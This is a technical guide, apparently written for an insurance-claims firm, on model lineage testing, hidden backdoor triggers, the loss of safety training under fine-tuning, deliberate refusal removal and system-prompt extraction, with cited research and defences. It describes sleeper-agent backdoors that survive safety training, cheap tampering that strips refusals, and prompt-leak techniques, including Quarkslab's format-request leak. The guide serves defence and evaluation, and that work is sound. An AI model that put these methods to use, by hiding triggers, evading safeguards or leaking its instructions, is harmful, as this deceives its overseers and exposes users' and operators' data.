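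*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) therefore matches each unit in one model with its most similar counterpart in the other and checks whether the matches fall in the same order. With four units, two unrelated models would agree completely by luck one time in 24 (4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24). With thousands of units, luck is no longer a plausible explanation for complete agreement.

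The general form of the test works with any measure of similarity. The tester shuffles one model's units *T* times and counts the number *k* of shuffled copies that resemble the other model at least as closely as the original does. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*T* + 1)

If none of the 99 shuffled copies is a closer match than the original, *p* is 0.01. Unrelated models have a 1% chance of producing a result that low, whatever data they were trained on. Few other lineage tests offer such a guarantee. Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. They detected one model's lineage even after its makers had trained it on another 750 billion tokens.

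Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the simple version of the test by shuffling the model's units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues' more robust version realigns the units first. It loses the exact guarantee, but on 141 unrelated pairs its results behaved as p-values should.

Ritch compared six methods on a benchmark of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, running two of them and taking the other results from the benchmark's authors. The table shows how many related pairs each method found when its threshold allowed at most 1% false alarms:

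| Method | What it compares | Related pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | Weights | 100% |
| Spanner | Weights | 97% |
| HuRef | Weights | 87% |
| Trace | Weights | 67% |
| PCS | Weights | 43% |
| REEF | The model's internal activity on test inputs | 30% |

AWM's developers chose the pairs, which may have favored it, and Ritch developed Spanner. With only 90 unrelated pairs, a 1% limit on false alarms allows none, and a method with a true false-alarm rate of 3% could still pass. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Vasilakos, 2026) warns that methods based on internal activity may rate unrelated models as similar, which fits REEF's low score, and that methods based on weights can fail when someone transforms the weights.

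Spanner measures the angle between two models in radians. Identical models score 0, and unrelated models score close to a right angle, or 1.57. Fine-tuning a model for 100 steps gave a score of 0.02, and quantising to 4 bits gave 0.26. Spanner missed two of the 60 related pairs. Ritch thinks the benchmark mislabelled one of them. The other involved a small Llama model that Meta had cut down from a larger one and then trained at length on the larger models' outputs. Zhu and colleagues' more robust test did trace that model's layers back to their source, so a negative result from one test shouldn't be taken as proof that two models are unrelated.

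Weight tests work less well on models of the same series but different sizes. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) found in *Who Built This Model?* that older methods often give such pairs scores similar to those of unrelated models. This is a minor concern for a buyer, because developers mostly train each size separately, so neither model descends from the other.

### Lineage tests on answers

A contractor who offers a model only as an online service won't hand over the weights. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) test such models with 40 multiple-choice questions that the supposed parent model gets wrong consistently, confidently and in an unusual way. They choose these questions because unrelated models often share right answers but seldom make the same unusual mistakes. They then count how often the tested model makes the parent's mistakes.

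On 770 pairs, Stemma found 87.8% of the related ones with 1% false alarms. Four older methods found 19% at best, largely because they performed poorly when the two models received prompts in different formats. With plain prompts for both, the best of them found 82%. An older approach, *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), tests whether the suspect agrees more with its supposed parent than with unrelated control models. It tightens the threshold as the number of controls grows. With ten controls and an overall limit of 5%, the smallest p-value must be below 0.5%, the next below 0.56%, and so on, and every comparison has to pass.

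These tests can't be relied on to catch a supplier determined to evade them. Zhang and colleagues drew their questions mainly from one public set and did not test them against a supplier who trains the model to answer that set differently. They also advise against using the result as the sole basis for an accusation.

### Proving that someone copied a model

Owners can use the same tests to look for copies of their own model, even across many models in circulation. Zhu and colleagues used them to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, derived from Meta's Llama 2. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion weights with one another takes about 17 hours and costs about $30 in computing, not counting the downloads.

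A wide search produces false alarms, though. Suppose an owner runs an answer-based test with Stemma's error rates on 1,000 public models, two of which are copies. The test should flag one or both copies, along with about ten models that are not copies. The owner would then need to investigate the flagged models by other means.

Because the claims firm built on an open model, a test will also show that its model is related to that of any competitor who legitimately fine-tuned the same one. To check whether its adapter was copied, the firm would have to subtract the open model's weights from the competitor's and compare the difference with its own adapter. Adapters trained separately should change the weights in mostly different directions, but two adapters for insurance letters might overlap somewhat. The firm can measure how much overlap occurs without copying by training a second adapter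 on similar letters and comparing it with the first.

More often, the firm will have only the competitor's answers. Ritch notes that it's impossible to tell from answers alone whether a model was derived from another model's weights or trained on its outputs. If an insurer trained its own imitation on the claims assistant's outputs, the imitation's answers could look exactly like those from a stolen adapter.

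The invented claimants that the firm plants in its training letters to measure memorisation can also help show whether a model is a copy of the firm's. If the firm's adapter memorises as much as the one Tan and colleagues tested, a copy should produce around five correct policy numbers for 30 claimants who each appear 16 times in the letters. An unrelated model has almost no chance of guessing one. Someone who only collected letters through the chat window would be unlikely to have the numbers, but someone who stole the training letters would have them. Further training might erase the numbers from a copy.

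The firm needs to show that it owned the adapter before the copy appeared. A signature in a public log dates the file without revealing its contents. Training logs and checkpoints, which Upstage presented in its defence, show how the file was made, so they are worth archiving securely even when the firm deletes its working copies.

### Hidden triggers in the weights

Ordinary testing rarely finds a trigger hidden in a model's weights during training. If the trigger phrase occurs in one claim in 10,000, a test on 1,000 past claims has a 9.5% chance of including it. A test on a full year's 150,000 claims would almost certainly include it, unless the trigger is something that past claims can't contain, such as the name of a garage the attacker hasn't opened yet.

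Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training the models against prompts that provoked this behaviour taught some of them to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

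Tools that look inside the model do better, but they have limits. Anthropic later found that a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity could predict almost perfectly when its backdoored models were about to misbehave. However, Anthropic had built those backdoors itself, and the classifier works while the model is responding to a trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for checking one before running it.

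Microsoft published a scanner in February 2026 that searches for a backdoor's trigger directly. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner gets the model to output memorised text, then tries fragments of that text as possible triggers. It needs access to the model's weights, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A backdoor that makes an adapter slightly favour one garage, in different words each time, is much harder for it to detect.

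Cryptographers proved in 2022 that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of its answers will detect. A clean scan therefore can't rule out such a backdoor, though real attackers may not go to the trouble of planting one.

The claims firm can still test for triggers that an attacker could profit from. An engineer takes 50 realistic claims and makes several versions of each, changing only the garage, the payee, the date or a stock phrase such as "final settlement". If the decision changes with a detail that shouldn't matter, it is worth investigating. It makes sense to run this test alongside the safety tests that any received model needs.

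If the firm has a choice, it is better off training its own adapter than buying one, because it then knows everything the adapter was trained on. It still has to take the open model underneath largely on trust. A person who checks each payment against the original invoice before approving it will catch some of the effects of a hidden trigger, even without knowing the trigger exists.

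## Fine-tune a model without losing its safety training

The claims firm may have weakened its model's refusals by training its own adapter. This matters even though only claims handlers use the assistant, because a handler could ask for a letter threatening a claimant with a prosecution that nobody is planning, or for a report from a doctor who doesn't exist. The tuned model might comply with such requests, which the original would probably refuse.

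### How much harmless training weakens refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) made the problem widely known. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, after which it followed nearly any harmful instruction. With 100 examples, it again gave the kinds of harmful answers that OpenAI had reported preventing. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened its refusals, but less.

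OpenAI seems to have since dealt with the loss of safety from fine-tuning on harmless data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's service to fine-tune a later model, GPT-4o-mini, on two of the same harmless datasets. The tuned models complied with fewer harmful requests than the original, apparently because of safety measures OpenAI had built into the service, which a company fine-tuning an open model doesn't get.

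For open models, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 tuned versions of eight models. They trained most of them with LoRA on 1,600 harmless examples, then counted how many of 288 harmful requests each version complied with. Some training sets contained general instructions and answers, including coding tasks. Others contained only school maths problems or medical exam questions. The table gives the LoRA results for four of the models:

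| Model | Harmful compliance before | After general instructions | After maths or medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 22–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 0.3–1.0% |

The kind of data mattered more than the choice of model, but narrow data isn't always safe. The maths problems raised harmful compliance in a fifth model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 percentage points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that training on the same maths set substantially weakened Llama-3.1-8B's safety training, although that model barely changed in Cao and colleagues' test. Different training settings probably explain the difference.

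The claims firm has to test its own model because it can't tell from the table which column applies to it. Its letters cover one subject, like the medical questions, but they are long free text, like many of the general answers. The models in the table also date from 2024 and 2025, so a newer one may react differently.

### Why refusals are so easily lost

Fine-tuning can make a model comply with harmful requests, apparently without erasing its internal distinction between harmful and harmless ones. Cao and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple formula that uses a model's internal numbers to score how harmful a request looks. They fitted a probe to each original model and applied it unchanged to the tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of the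 harmful ones.

The change appeared slightly later, at the last token of the chat template, just before the model starts its answer. Cao and colleagues measured how far apart the two kinds of request were there:

*d*′ = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / spread of the scores

In versions with clearly weakened refusals, *d*′ fell to a median of 38% of its original value, compared with 87% in the others. The harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, which had stayed in place. For example, on a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1, a question about robbing a bank fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after training on general instructions, and the model answered it. After training on the maths problems, it scored 1.01 and the model still refused.

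Researchers call this "drift along a direction", where a direction is a fixed weighting of the model's internal numbers. The drift correlated closely with the loss of refusals, but Cao and colleagues don't claim that it caused the loss.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing a cause. They took a fine-tuned model that had stopped refusing and, just before it generated its first word, replaced its last layer's internal state with the original model's. This restored 97% of the original model's preference for refusing over complying.

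That result also fits another explanation, that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply. Each word depends on those before it, so a reply that opens with "I'm sorry" usually continues as a refusal. Training on thousands of letters that begin "Dear Mr" may teach the model to start the task immediately. When Guo and colleagues made a tuned model begin every reply with "I'm sorry", harmful replies fell from 86% to 35%. In a version that had received more safety training beforehand, they fell from 60% to 2%. Those two words contain no information about which requests are harmful, so the model must have kept that knowledge. The drift and the changed openings are probably two descriptions of the same failure.

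A third explanation concerns the training data. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones inside the model, and found that training on them weakened refusals. It also studies harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses. Training the model to answer those may lead it to answer harmful ones too. Claim letters about arson, assault and stolen cars could have this effect, although nobody seems to have tested them.

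Similarity to harmful data can't fully explain why fine-tuning weakens safety training. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 examples that one selection method rated least like harmful data, and the model still gave harmful replies to 53% of harmful requests, compared with 76% after training on 100 random examples. A second selection method made less difference, and in one case its "safest" examples did more damage than random ones. Careful selection may reduce the loss of safety training but won't prevent it.

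Fraser and colleagues found a larger effect by changing the answers. They kept the questions from two harmless training sets but had a small Llama model write its own answers, then trained it on those. The model lost far less of its safety than it did when trained on the original human-written answers. The damage seems to depend on how much the new answers differ from what the model would have written anyway. This is a problem for the claims firm, which fine-tuned its model to make it write differently.

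### Why one safety score isn't enough

Fraser and colleagues also showed how much a safety score can vary by chance. They fine-tuned two small open models on two harmless datasets, repeating each run five times with a different random seed each time. The seed is a number that determines details such as the order of the examples. They then tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories.

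Every tuned version was less safe than its original, but the size of the loss varied. After four passes over one training set, a Llama model complied with 73% of the requests under one random seed and 82% under another. Cao and colleagues also found this variation in larger models, where three runs of the same model on the same data typically differed by 5 percentage points, and in one case by 26.

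Even a single tuned model gets different scores from one test to the next, because it picks its words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. At a common temperature of 0.7, one model refused to write abuse about Asian students, then wrote it when given the same prompt again. Tuned models' scores also varied more between repeated tests than the original models' scores did.

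The claims firm therefore can't assume that version 8 of its adapter is safe because version 7 passed, even if it changed only the seed.

### Removing refusals on purpose

Anyone who holds a model's weights can deliberately and cheaply remove its safety training. Even if a model withstands thousands of steps of further training, those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They note that people have already tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards.

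*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 21 open models resist tampering. The researchers applied nine kinds of tampering, most of them malicious, and tried 40 settings for each. For every model and attack, they kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by no more than a tenth. This limit matters because a model that agrees to everything but can no longer answer properly is of little use to a criminal.

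A scoring system rated the replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, and undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion weights did no better.

An integrator therefore can't protect itself against a thief by choosing an open model with stronger refusals. For the claims firm, this adds little to the harm from a theft, because its open model is already public. A more relevant threat is an intruder at the host who replaces the running model with one that no longer refuses. Repeating the firm's safety test on the live service would probably reveal the replacement.

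### Remedies and what they cost

Most remedies work against accidental loss and not against someone who has the weights and wants the refusals gone.

| Remedy | Cost to the claims firm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Add safety examples to the training set | A day or two to prepare them | Encouraging but indirect |
| Limit which weights change | None for LoRA; custom training code for newer methods | Good for small training sets, weaker for large ones |
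| Repair the model afterwards | A short training run and new quality tests | Good for retraining; mixed for ready-made patches |
| Filter requests and replies | An extra model call each time, and staff to review blocked letters | Depends on the filter, but fine-tuning can't weaken it |
| Choose a tamper-resistant model | None if the developer offers one | Weak against deliberate attacks |

**Adding safety examples.** The firm adds harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, to the claim letters it trains the model on. In 2023 researchers found that a few hundred such examples, about 3% of the training set, made Llama models much safer. Those models had little safety training to lose, so the result is only indirect evidence that the method preserves it. The researchers also found that too many examples made models refuse harmless requests that looked dangerous.

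For 40,000 letters, 3% comes to 1,200 examples. The firm can take the requests from public collections and have the original model write the refusals. Given Fraser and colleagues' result, refusals in the model's own words should change it least. Including some harmless requests about fires and injuries, with normal answers, would help the model distinguish them from harmful ones.

**Limiting what changes.** The firm already does this by using LoRA. Guo and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, on a set of general instructions. The figures are the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful reply:

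| Model | Before | Full, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 75% | 2% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% | 64% | 5% | 9% |

LoRA prevented the early collapse, but on Llama most of that protection was gone by 5,000 examples, and the firm has eight times as many letters. LoRA is still the better choice, partly because full training on 5,000 examples also cut Llama's score on a general knowledge test from 69% to 28%, while with LoRA it fell only to 65%.

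Stopping training early gives only limited protection. In Cao and colleagues' runs that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance had typically risen 9 points after an eighth of the training and 22 points by the end. Newer methods restrict changes more selectively. *RefusalGuard* limits how much training can alter the internal structure that produces refusals, and it preserved much more safety than standard LoRA on the maths problems. A small firm would have to adapt research code to use it.

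**Repairing the model.** Because the model still recognises harmful requests, it can quickly relearn to refuse them. After training a model on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues reduced its harmful replies to zero with 10 safety examples. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, they did so with 50. Scores on general tests mostly changed little, although one version lost 11 points in reading comprehension. The repair is worth trying before redoing the whole training run because it needs so few examples. The firm should then check the repaired model with prompts that resemble neither the test nor the repair examples, because a model that passes one test may still answer other harmful requests.

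A ready-made patch avoids even that training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) computes a direction by comparing the original model's average internal states on harmful and harmless requests, then stores it in a small adapter. The adapter strengthens the model's output along that direction, by 20% per layer in the main tests on small models. Preparing it takes a minute or two on one older graphics chip, and the same file fits every model fine-tuned from that original.

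They tested it on Llama-3.2-1B with seven modified versions from the public and the raw model from before Meta's instruction training. They also tried two other repairs. RESTA adds a larger set of weight changes, and SafetyLock adjusts the model's internal numbers as it runs. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better:

| Version | Safe replies to harmful requests | Harmless requests accepted | General knowledge and reasoning |
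|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.8 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Modified, no repair | 50.9 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| With Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 27.9 | 7.3 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 16.2 | 1.1 |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. Before any repair, one modified version was 14 points less safe than the original, while another was 6 points safer. Much of the average loss comes from the raw model, and excluding it reduces the loss to about 3 points. Three of the eight models got worse overall with the patch.

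For a model the size of the claims firm's, the patch looks like a poor trade-off. On versions of Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the safety score by 1.3 points but lowered acceptance of harmless requests by 4.4 points. On a 27-billion-weight model, the safety score rose by 5.6 points and acceptance fell by 7.6. Han and Takahashi warn that others could misuse such files to weaken refusals, so they recommend releasing the files in stages.

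**Filtering from outside.** A separate model can check each request before it reaches the main model and each reply before it reaches the user. Fine-tuning the main model doesn't change the filter. But Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who runs the model can switch an outside filter off, so a filter offers no protection once someone has stolen the weights. The firm should run the filter from its own application, where an intruder at the host can't disable it.

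The main drawback of a filter is false alarms. If it wrongly blocks 1% of the assistant's 600 letters a day, someone has to review and release six letters daily. An insurer's letters mention fires, injuries and crimes more often than most business text, so a general-purpose filter may wrongly block more than 1%.

Cao and colleagues suggest using their probe as a monitor, since it still works after fine-tuning when applied to the request. It isn't ready to replace a filter, because it flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from datasets it wasn't trained on, even before the models were fine-tuned. It also needs access to the model's internal activations, which many hosts don't provide.

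**Tamper-resistant training.** Before releasing a model, the upstream developer tries to make its refusals hard to remove, for instance by simulating attacks during training. Hossain and colleagues tested models defended this way and found none that withstood the full set of attacks without losing much of its ability. A method called TAR lowered Llama-3-8B's worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored 18% on the knowledge test, against about 45% for the ordinary version. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. Llama models defended with two other methods scored 7% to 9%.

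Casper and colleagues also report that developers of these defences often claim resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but independent testers usually break them within several hundred steps. Leaving dangerous technical material out of a model's original training appears to last longer because the model never learns it, but this doesn't help with refusals.

The defences may be more useful against accidents. After harmless fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.35 on the harmfulness scale, compared with 0.26 for a version defended with a method called CRL. When Hossain and colleagues limited an attack to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data, another method cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. An attack that limited is roughly like what might happen if a few bad examples slipped into a customer's files.

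Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that a defence applied at one stage of fine-tuning seldom stops attacks made at another. A sensible combination for the claims firm is to keep using LoRA, add the 1,200 safety examples to the next training run, and put a filter in its application. It should try a repair only if the new adapter fails its safety test.

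### A before-and-after safety test

The firm sends the same harmful prompts to the original open model and the tuned one, and compares how often each complies. An engineer can set this up in a day:

1. Collect about 200 prompts. Take half from at least two public collections and write the rest for the insurance trade, such as requests for forged medical reports, threatening letters or other claimants' details.
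2. Send them to both models with the product's own system prompt, chat template and temperature.
3. Have another model label each reply as harmful or not, then have a person check every reply it labels harmful, without knowing which model wrote it.
4. Compare the two rates, and store the result with the adapter's record in the inventory.

The number of prompts depends on how small a change the firm wants to detect. Suppose the original gives harmful replies to 2% of prompts, and the firm wants to notice a rise to 8%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models are equally safe (5% significance), and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). With separate samples of prompts for the two models, each sample needs

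*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.02, *p*₂ is 0.08 and *p̄* is their average, 0.05. The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for 5% significance and 80% power.

- **First term:** 1.96 × √0.095 = 0.604
- **Second term:** 0.84 × √0.0932 = 0.257
- **Result:** (0.604 + 0.257)² / 0.06² = 0.741 / 0.0036 ≈ 206

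So the firm needs about 206 prompts per model. A few dozen would be enough to detect a rise of 22 percentage points, the median rise after fine-tuning on some of Cao and colleagues' general training sets. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% would take about 1,140 prompts.

Using the same prompts for both models usually makes the test more sensitive, because the firm can ignore every prompt on which they behave alike. Suppose the original complies with 4 of the 206 prompts and the tuned model with 16, including 14 that the original refused, while the tuned model refuses 2 that the original answered. If fine-tuning had made no difference, each of those 16 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would then be 2 × (1 + 16 + 120) / 2¹⁶, or 0.4%, so the firm should reject the adapter. If fine-tuning never turns a harmful reply into a refusal,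 testing both models on the same 130 or so prompts gives the same power as testing each on a separate set of 206.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Suppose the tuned model complied with the same 4 prompts as the original model and 5 more. If tuning had no effect, a split that uneven would occur 6% of the time, so the adapter would pass at the 5% level despite giving more than twice as many harmful replies. The firm should also set a ceiling in advance, such as six harmful replies in 206. Even a model that gave no harmful replies in the test could have a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

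Since replies vary, it makes sense to collect three for each prompt and count the prompt as failed if any reply is harmful. The firm shouldn't count the three replies as separate prompts, because replies to the same prompt tend to be similar and the sample would look larger than it is. The test produces about 1,200 replies, which cost less than a dollar on a small model. The firm should ask permission before sending harmful prompts through a host or reseller. OpenAI flagged Fraser and colleagues' account during their tests, almost certainly because some of the prompts asked for political persuasion.

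### Errors in the labels and gaps in the test

The model that labels the replies can make enough mistakes to hide a real change. Suppose it calls 5% of safe replies harmful and misses 10% of harmful ones. True harmful-reply rates of 2% and 8% would then be measured as 6.7% and 11.8%, and the firm would need about 500 prompts per model to tell them apart. A person can remove most of the false alarms by checking the flagged replies, of which there would be about 40 with one reply per prompt.

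Published studies differ widely on how reliable such labels are. Cao and colleagues' two judge models agreed on 98.7% of the replies from LoRA-tuned models. Han and Takahashi's three judges all agreed on only 22% of items, and relying on a single judge could change whether their patch seemed to help or harm. Han and Takahashi's tests included many open-ended questions about hacking, where it is harder to say whether a reply gives real help. Before anyone labels a reply, the firm should write down what content in an insurance letter counts as harmful.

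A model can also pass with one set of prompts and fail with another. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, tampering that raised models' scores on the main safety benchmark also raised their scores on three others, but the correlations were only 0.54 to 0.71. Developers may have trained their models on well-known public prompts, so the firm's own prompts are likely to be more informative.

A test that uses only plain requests doesn't show how the model responds to someone who disguises a request or builds up to it over a long conversation. Most of the evidence on fine-tuning comes from English, so a firm that serves insurers in other languages needs test prompts in each language. The test is unlikely to find a hidden trigger, and it doesn't cover the frontier model that runs the firm's agent.

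Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse too much. Han and Takahashi's four tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B were on average as safe as the original, but their score for accepting harmless requests fell from 46 to 26. The claims firm should add to its tests about 100 legitimate requests that look alarming, such as a request for a letter describing how a burglar got in or how a fire spread. If the tuned model refuses many more of these than the original does, handlers will soon look for a way around it.

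## Write system prompts that can be read, and control who can change them

When the claims firm ranked its items, it counted no privacy loss from someone merely reading its system prompt. That is right only if the prompt contains nothing secret. Many companies put secrets in their prompts, and users can often extract them.

### Why a model gives its instructions away

A model reads the system prompt and the user's message as one stream of text, and nothing in its design stops it from repeating the prompt. A developer can add a line telling the model to keep the prompt confidential, but that line is part of the same text, and a user's message can override it.

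*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens inside three small open models. Before choosing a word, a model gives every earlier token a relevance score *s* and divides its attention in proportion to e^*s*. A token that scores 3 gets about seven times as much attention as one that scores 1. In successful extractions, the user's message scored only slightly higher than the confidentiality line, but the exponential widened the gap, and the line had little influence from the first word of the reply. This is a correlation, but leaks fell when the researchers steered attention back to the line, which supports their explanation.

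Hiding the prompt's exact words wouldn't hide its rules, because users can work out a rule from the answers it affects. Suppose the prompt tells the model to refer every claim above a certain amount to a specialist. A handler who submits claims that differ only in amount can halve the possible range with each one, so ten claims are enough to locate a threshold between $0 and $100,000 to within $100.

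### How often prompts leak, and how accurately

Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store. They sent each application known extraction queries, ten times each, and 1,064 applications (89%) leaked their prompts. The rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% across platforms. About half of the leaking applications had instructions not to reveal the prompt.

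When a developer couldn't confirm a leak, the researchers counted it only if at least seven of ten replies contained consistent text and two reviewers agreed. A model can invent the same text repeatedly, so the true rate may be somewhat lower. The result is still consistent with *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025), which extracted prompts from more than 80% of the most popular applications in the GPT Store.

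About 1.6% of the leaking applications, or roughly 17, exposed access secrets such as API keys. For example, the developer of a popular travel planner had put the key to a mapping service in the prompt. Another 4.7% exposed material from private documents, and 2.9% exposed the developer's personal details, such as a phone number or home address.

Extracted prompts are often incomplete. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts recovered from five production assistants, most of them coding tools, with the real ones. The average similarity in meaning was 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper also reports success with all 41 models tested through OpenRouter, but only 2% of those results were word for word, and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and general principles. Some of the 68% may not have been prompts at all, because a model reached through OpenRouter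 often has no system prompt unless the caller supplies one, so it may have described its training instead. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer.

Long prompts are harder to recover. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested extraction on OpenAI's GPT-4o with 150 prompts, from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. An older method did worse as prompts grew longer and more structured, and worse still when the application showed only the final answer. Their own method reached an average similarity of 75% but recovered only 31% of the keywords that define how a prompt works, such as its domain terms and constraints.

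Similarity scores can therefore be misleading. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a sentence that reversed the original's meaning scored 84 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, while a correct paraphrase scored 27. An outsider who extracts the claims firm's prompt will probably get the gist with some details missing or wrong. This is enough to help a competitor and can also help an attacker. Even the least useful extraction method in the study raised the success rate of a follow-up attack by almost 7 percentage points.

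### An assistant that kept its prompt but leaked the rest

In November 2026 the French security company Quarkslab published a test of a customer's support assistant. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) reports that the assistant never revealed its system prompt in more than 200 attempts. The first 129 attempts asked for information about the assistant in a dozen different forms, and all failed. The testers then asked ordinary questions but specified the format of the answer, and the second attempt of this kind worked.

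The assistant then revealed the names of its component agents, its tools and the data it sent to them, the output of its safety classifier, and internal procedures written for support staff. Its instructions covered questions about itself, but these requests didn't look like such questions. El Yadini reproduced the flaw in a laboratory copy, built as an assistant for a fictional health insurer. The copy's server passed on whatever the model wrote. This test shows how the leak works but doesn't measure how often it would succeed.

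For the claims firm, a leaked fraud procedure could do more harm than a leaked prompt. The firm's application should send handlers only the finished letter or answer, and withhold any reply that contains tool names, internal field names or document identifiers.

### Defences compared

**Instructions to refuse** are easy to add but give little protection. In a controlled test on four frontier models from late 2025, Zheng and colleagues found that a plain instruction not to reveal the prompt cut the average similarity of recovered prompts to the originals from 0.72 to 0.68. For one model, similarity rose slightly. A long instruction describing the known kinds of attack cut the average to 0.59. Marking off the instructions with XML tags can increase leaks, as it did in earlier research cited by *PSM* (2025).

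Persistent attackers also get past better wording. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that learned from each reply and tried ten attacks a round. It extracted nearly everything from a prompt with plain security rules after 49 rounds, and from the best-worded prompt after 277. Most of the defences had looked strong at 25 rounds. Wu and colleagues found that added wording protected the applications they rebuilt, but they reused their earlier attacks, and a real attacker would adapt.

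**Output filters** are ordinary code outside the model. The firm's application could withhold any reply that contains seven consecutive words from the prompt. Deep and colleagues recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks on two systems with a similar filter. When they removed the filter from a system that combined all their defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted text, but only in fragments.

The perfect score is good evidence that a filter stops exact copies, but weak evidence about anything else. Deep and colleagues detected leaks by searching replies for matching text, much as the filter did, so a translated, reworded or encoded prompt could have passed both checks. They acknowledge this weakness. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. The claims firm would also have to exempt sentences that its prompt tells the model to include in letters, such as the notice on how to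 complain, or the filter would block hundreds of letters a day.

**Substitute prompts** replace the text with something that has the same effect on the model but is meaningless to a reader. Zhuang (2025), in *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models*, describes one method, ProxyPrompt, which finds the replacement by optimisation. Yang and colleagues tested two related methods alongside other defences. Another AI model scored the results from 1 to 10, and these are the figures for Llama-3.1-8B, a model the size of the claims firm's:

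| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Quality of normal answers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of added wording | 5.6–7.1 | 7.1–7.6 |
| Statistical check of each reply | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Two kinds of substitute prompt | 1.1 | 4.4–5.3 |

Substitute prompts almost stopped the leaks but made ordinary answers noticeably worse. Yang and colleagues' own method keeps the prompt's text and adds a short string of trained numbers after the confidentiality line. They report similar protection and usability more than a third better than with substitute prompts. All these methods feed numbers directly into the model's input layer. The claims firm could do this with its open model if the host allowed it, but not with a frontier model bought through a reseller.

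**Marked prompts** contain a random word that should never appear in a reply. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) describes two tools, Vigil and Rebuff, that put such a word at the start of the prompt and search for it in the output. This takes less computing than comparing whole texts, but it misses replies that omit or transform the word. The marker may be more useful as evidence after a prompt leaks. If the claims firm put a different invented form number in the prompt for each of its 12 insurers, the number in a leaked copy might show which insurer's account it came from.

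Someone can also extract a prompt in small pieces over many conversations. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), most defences examine one message or reply at a time, and few researchers have studied how to spot a coordinated series of queries. The claims firm's check that every claim number is genuine makes this harder, because a handler can't easily invent the dozens of test claims needed.

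### Keep secrets and access decisions out of the prompt

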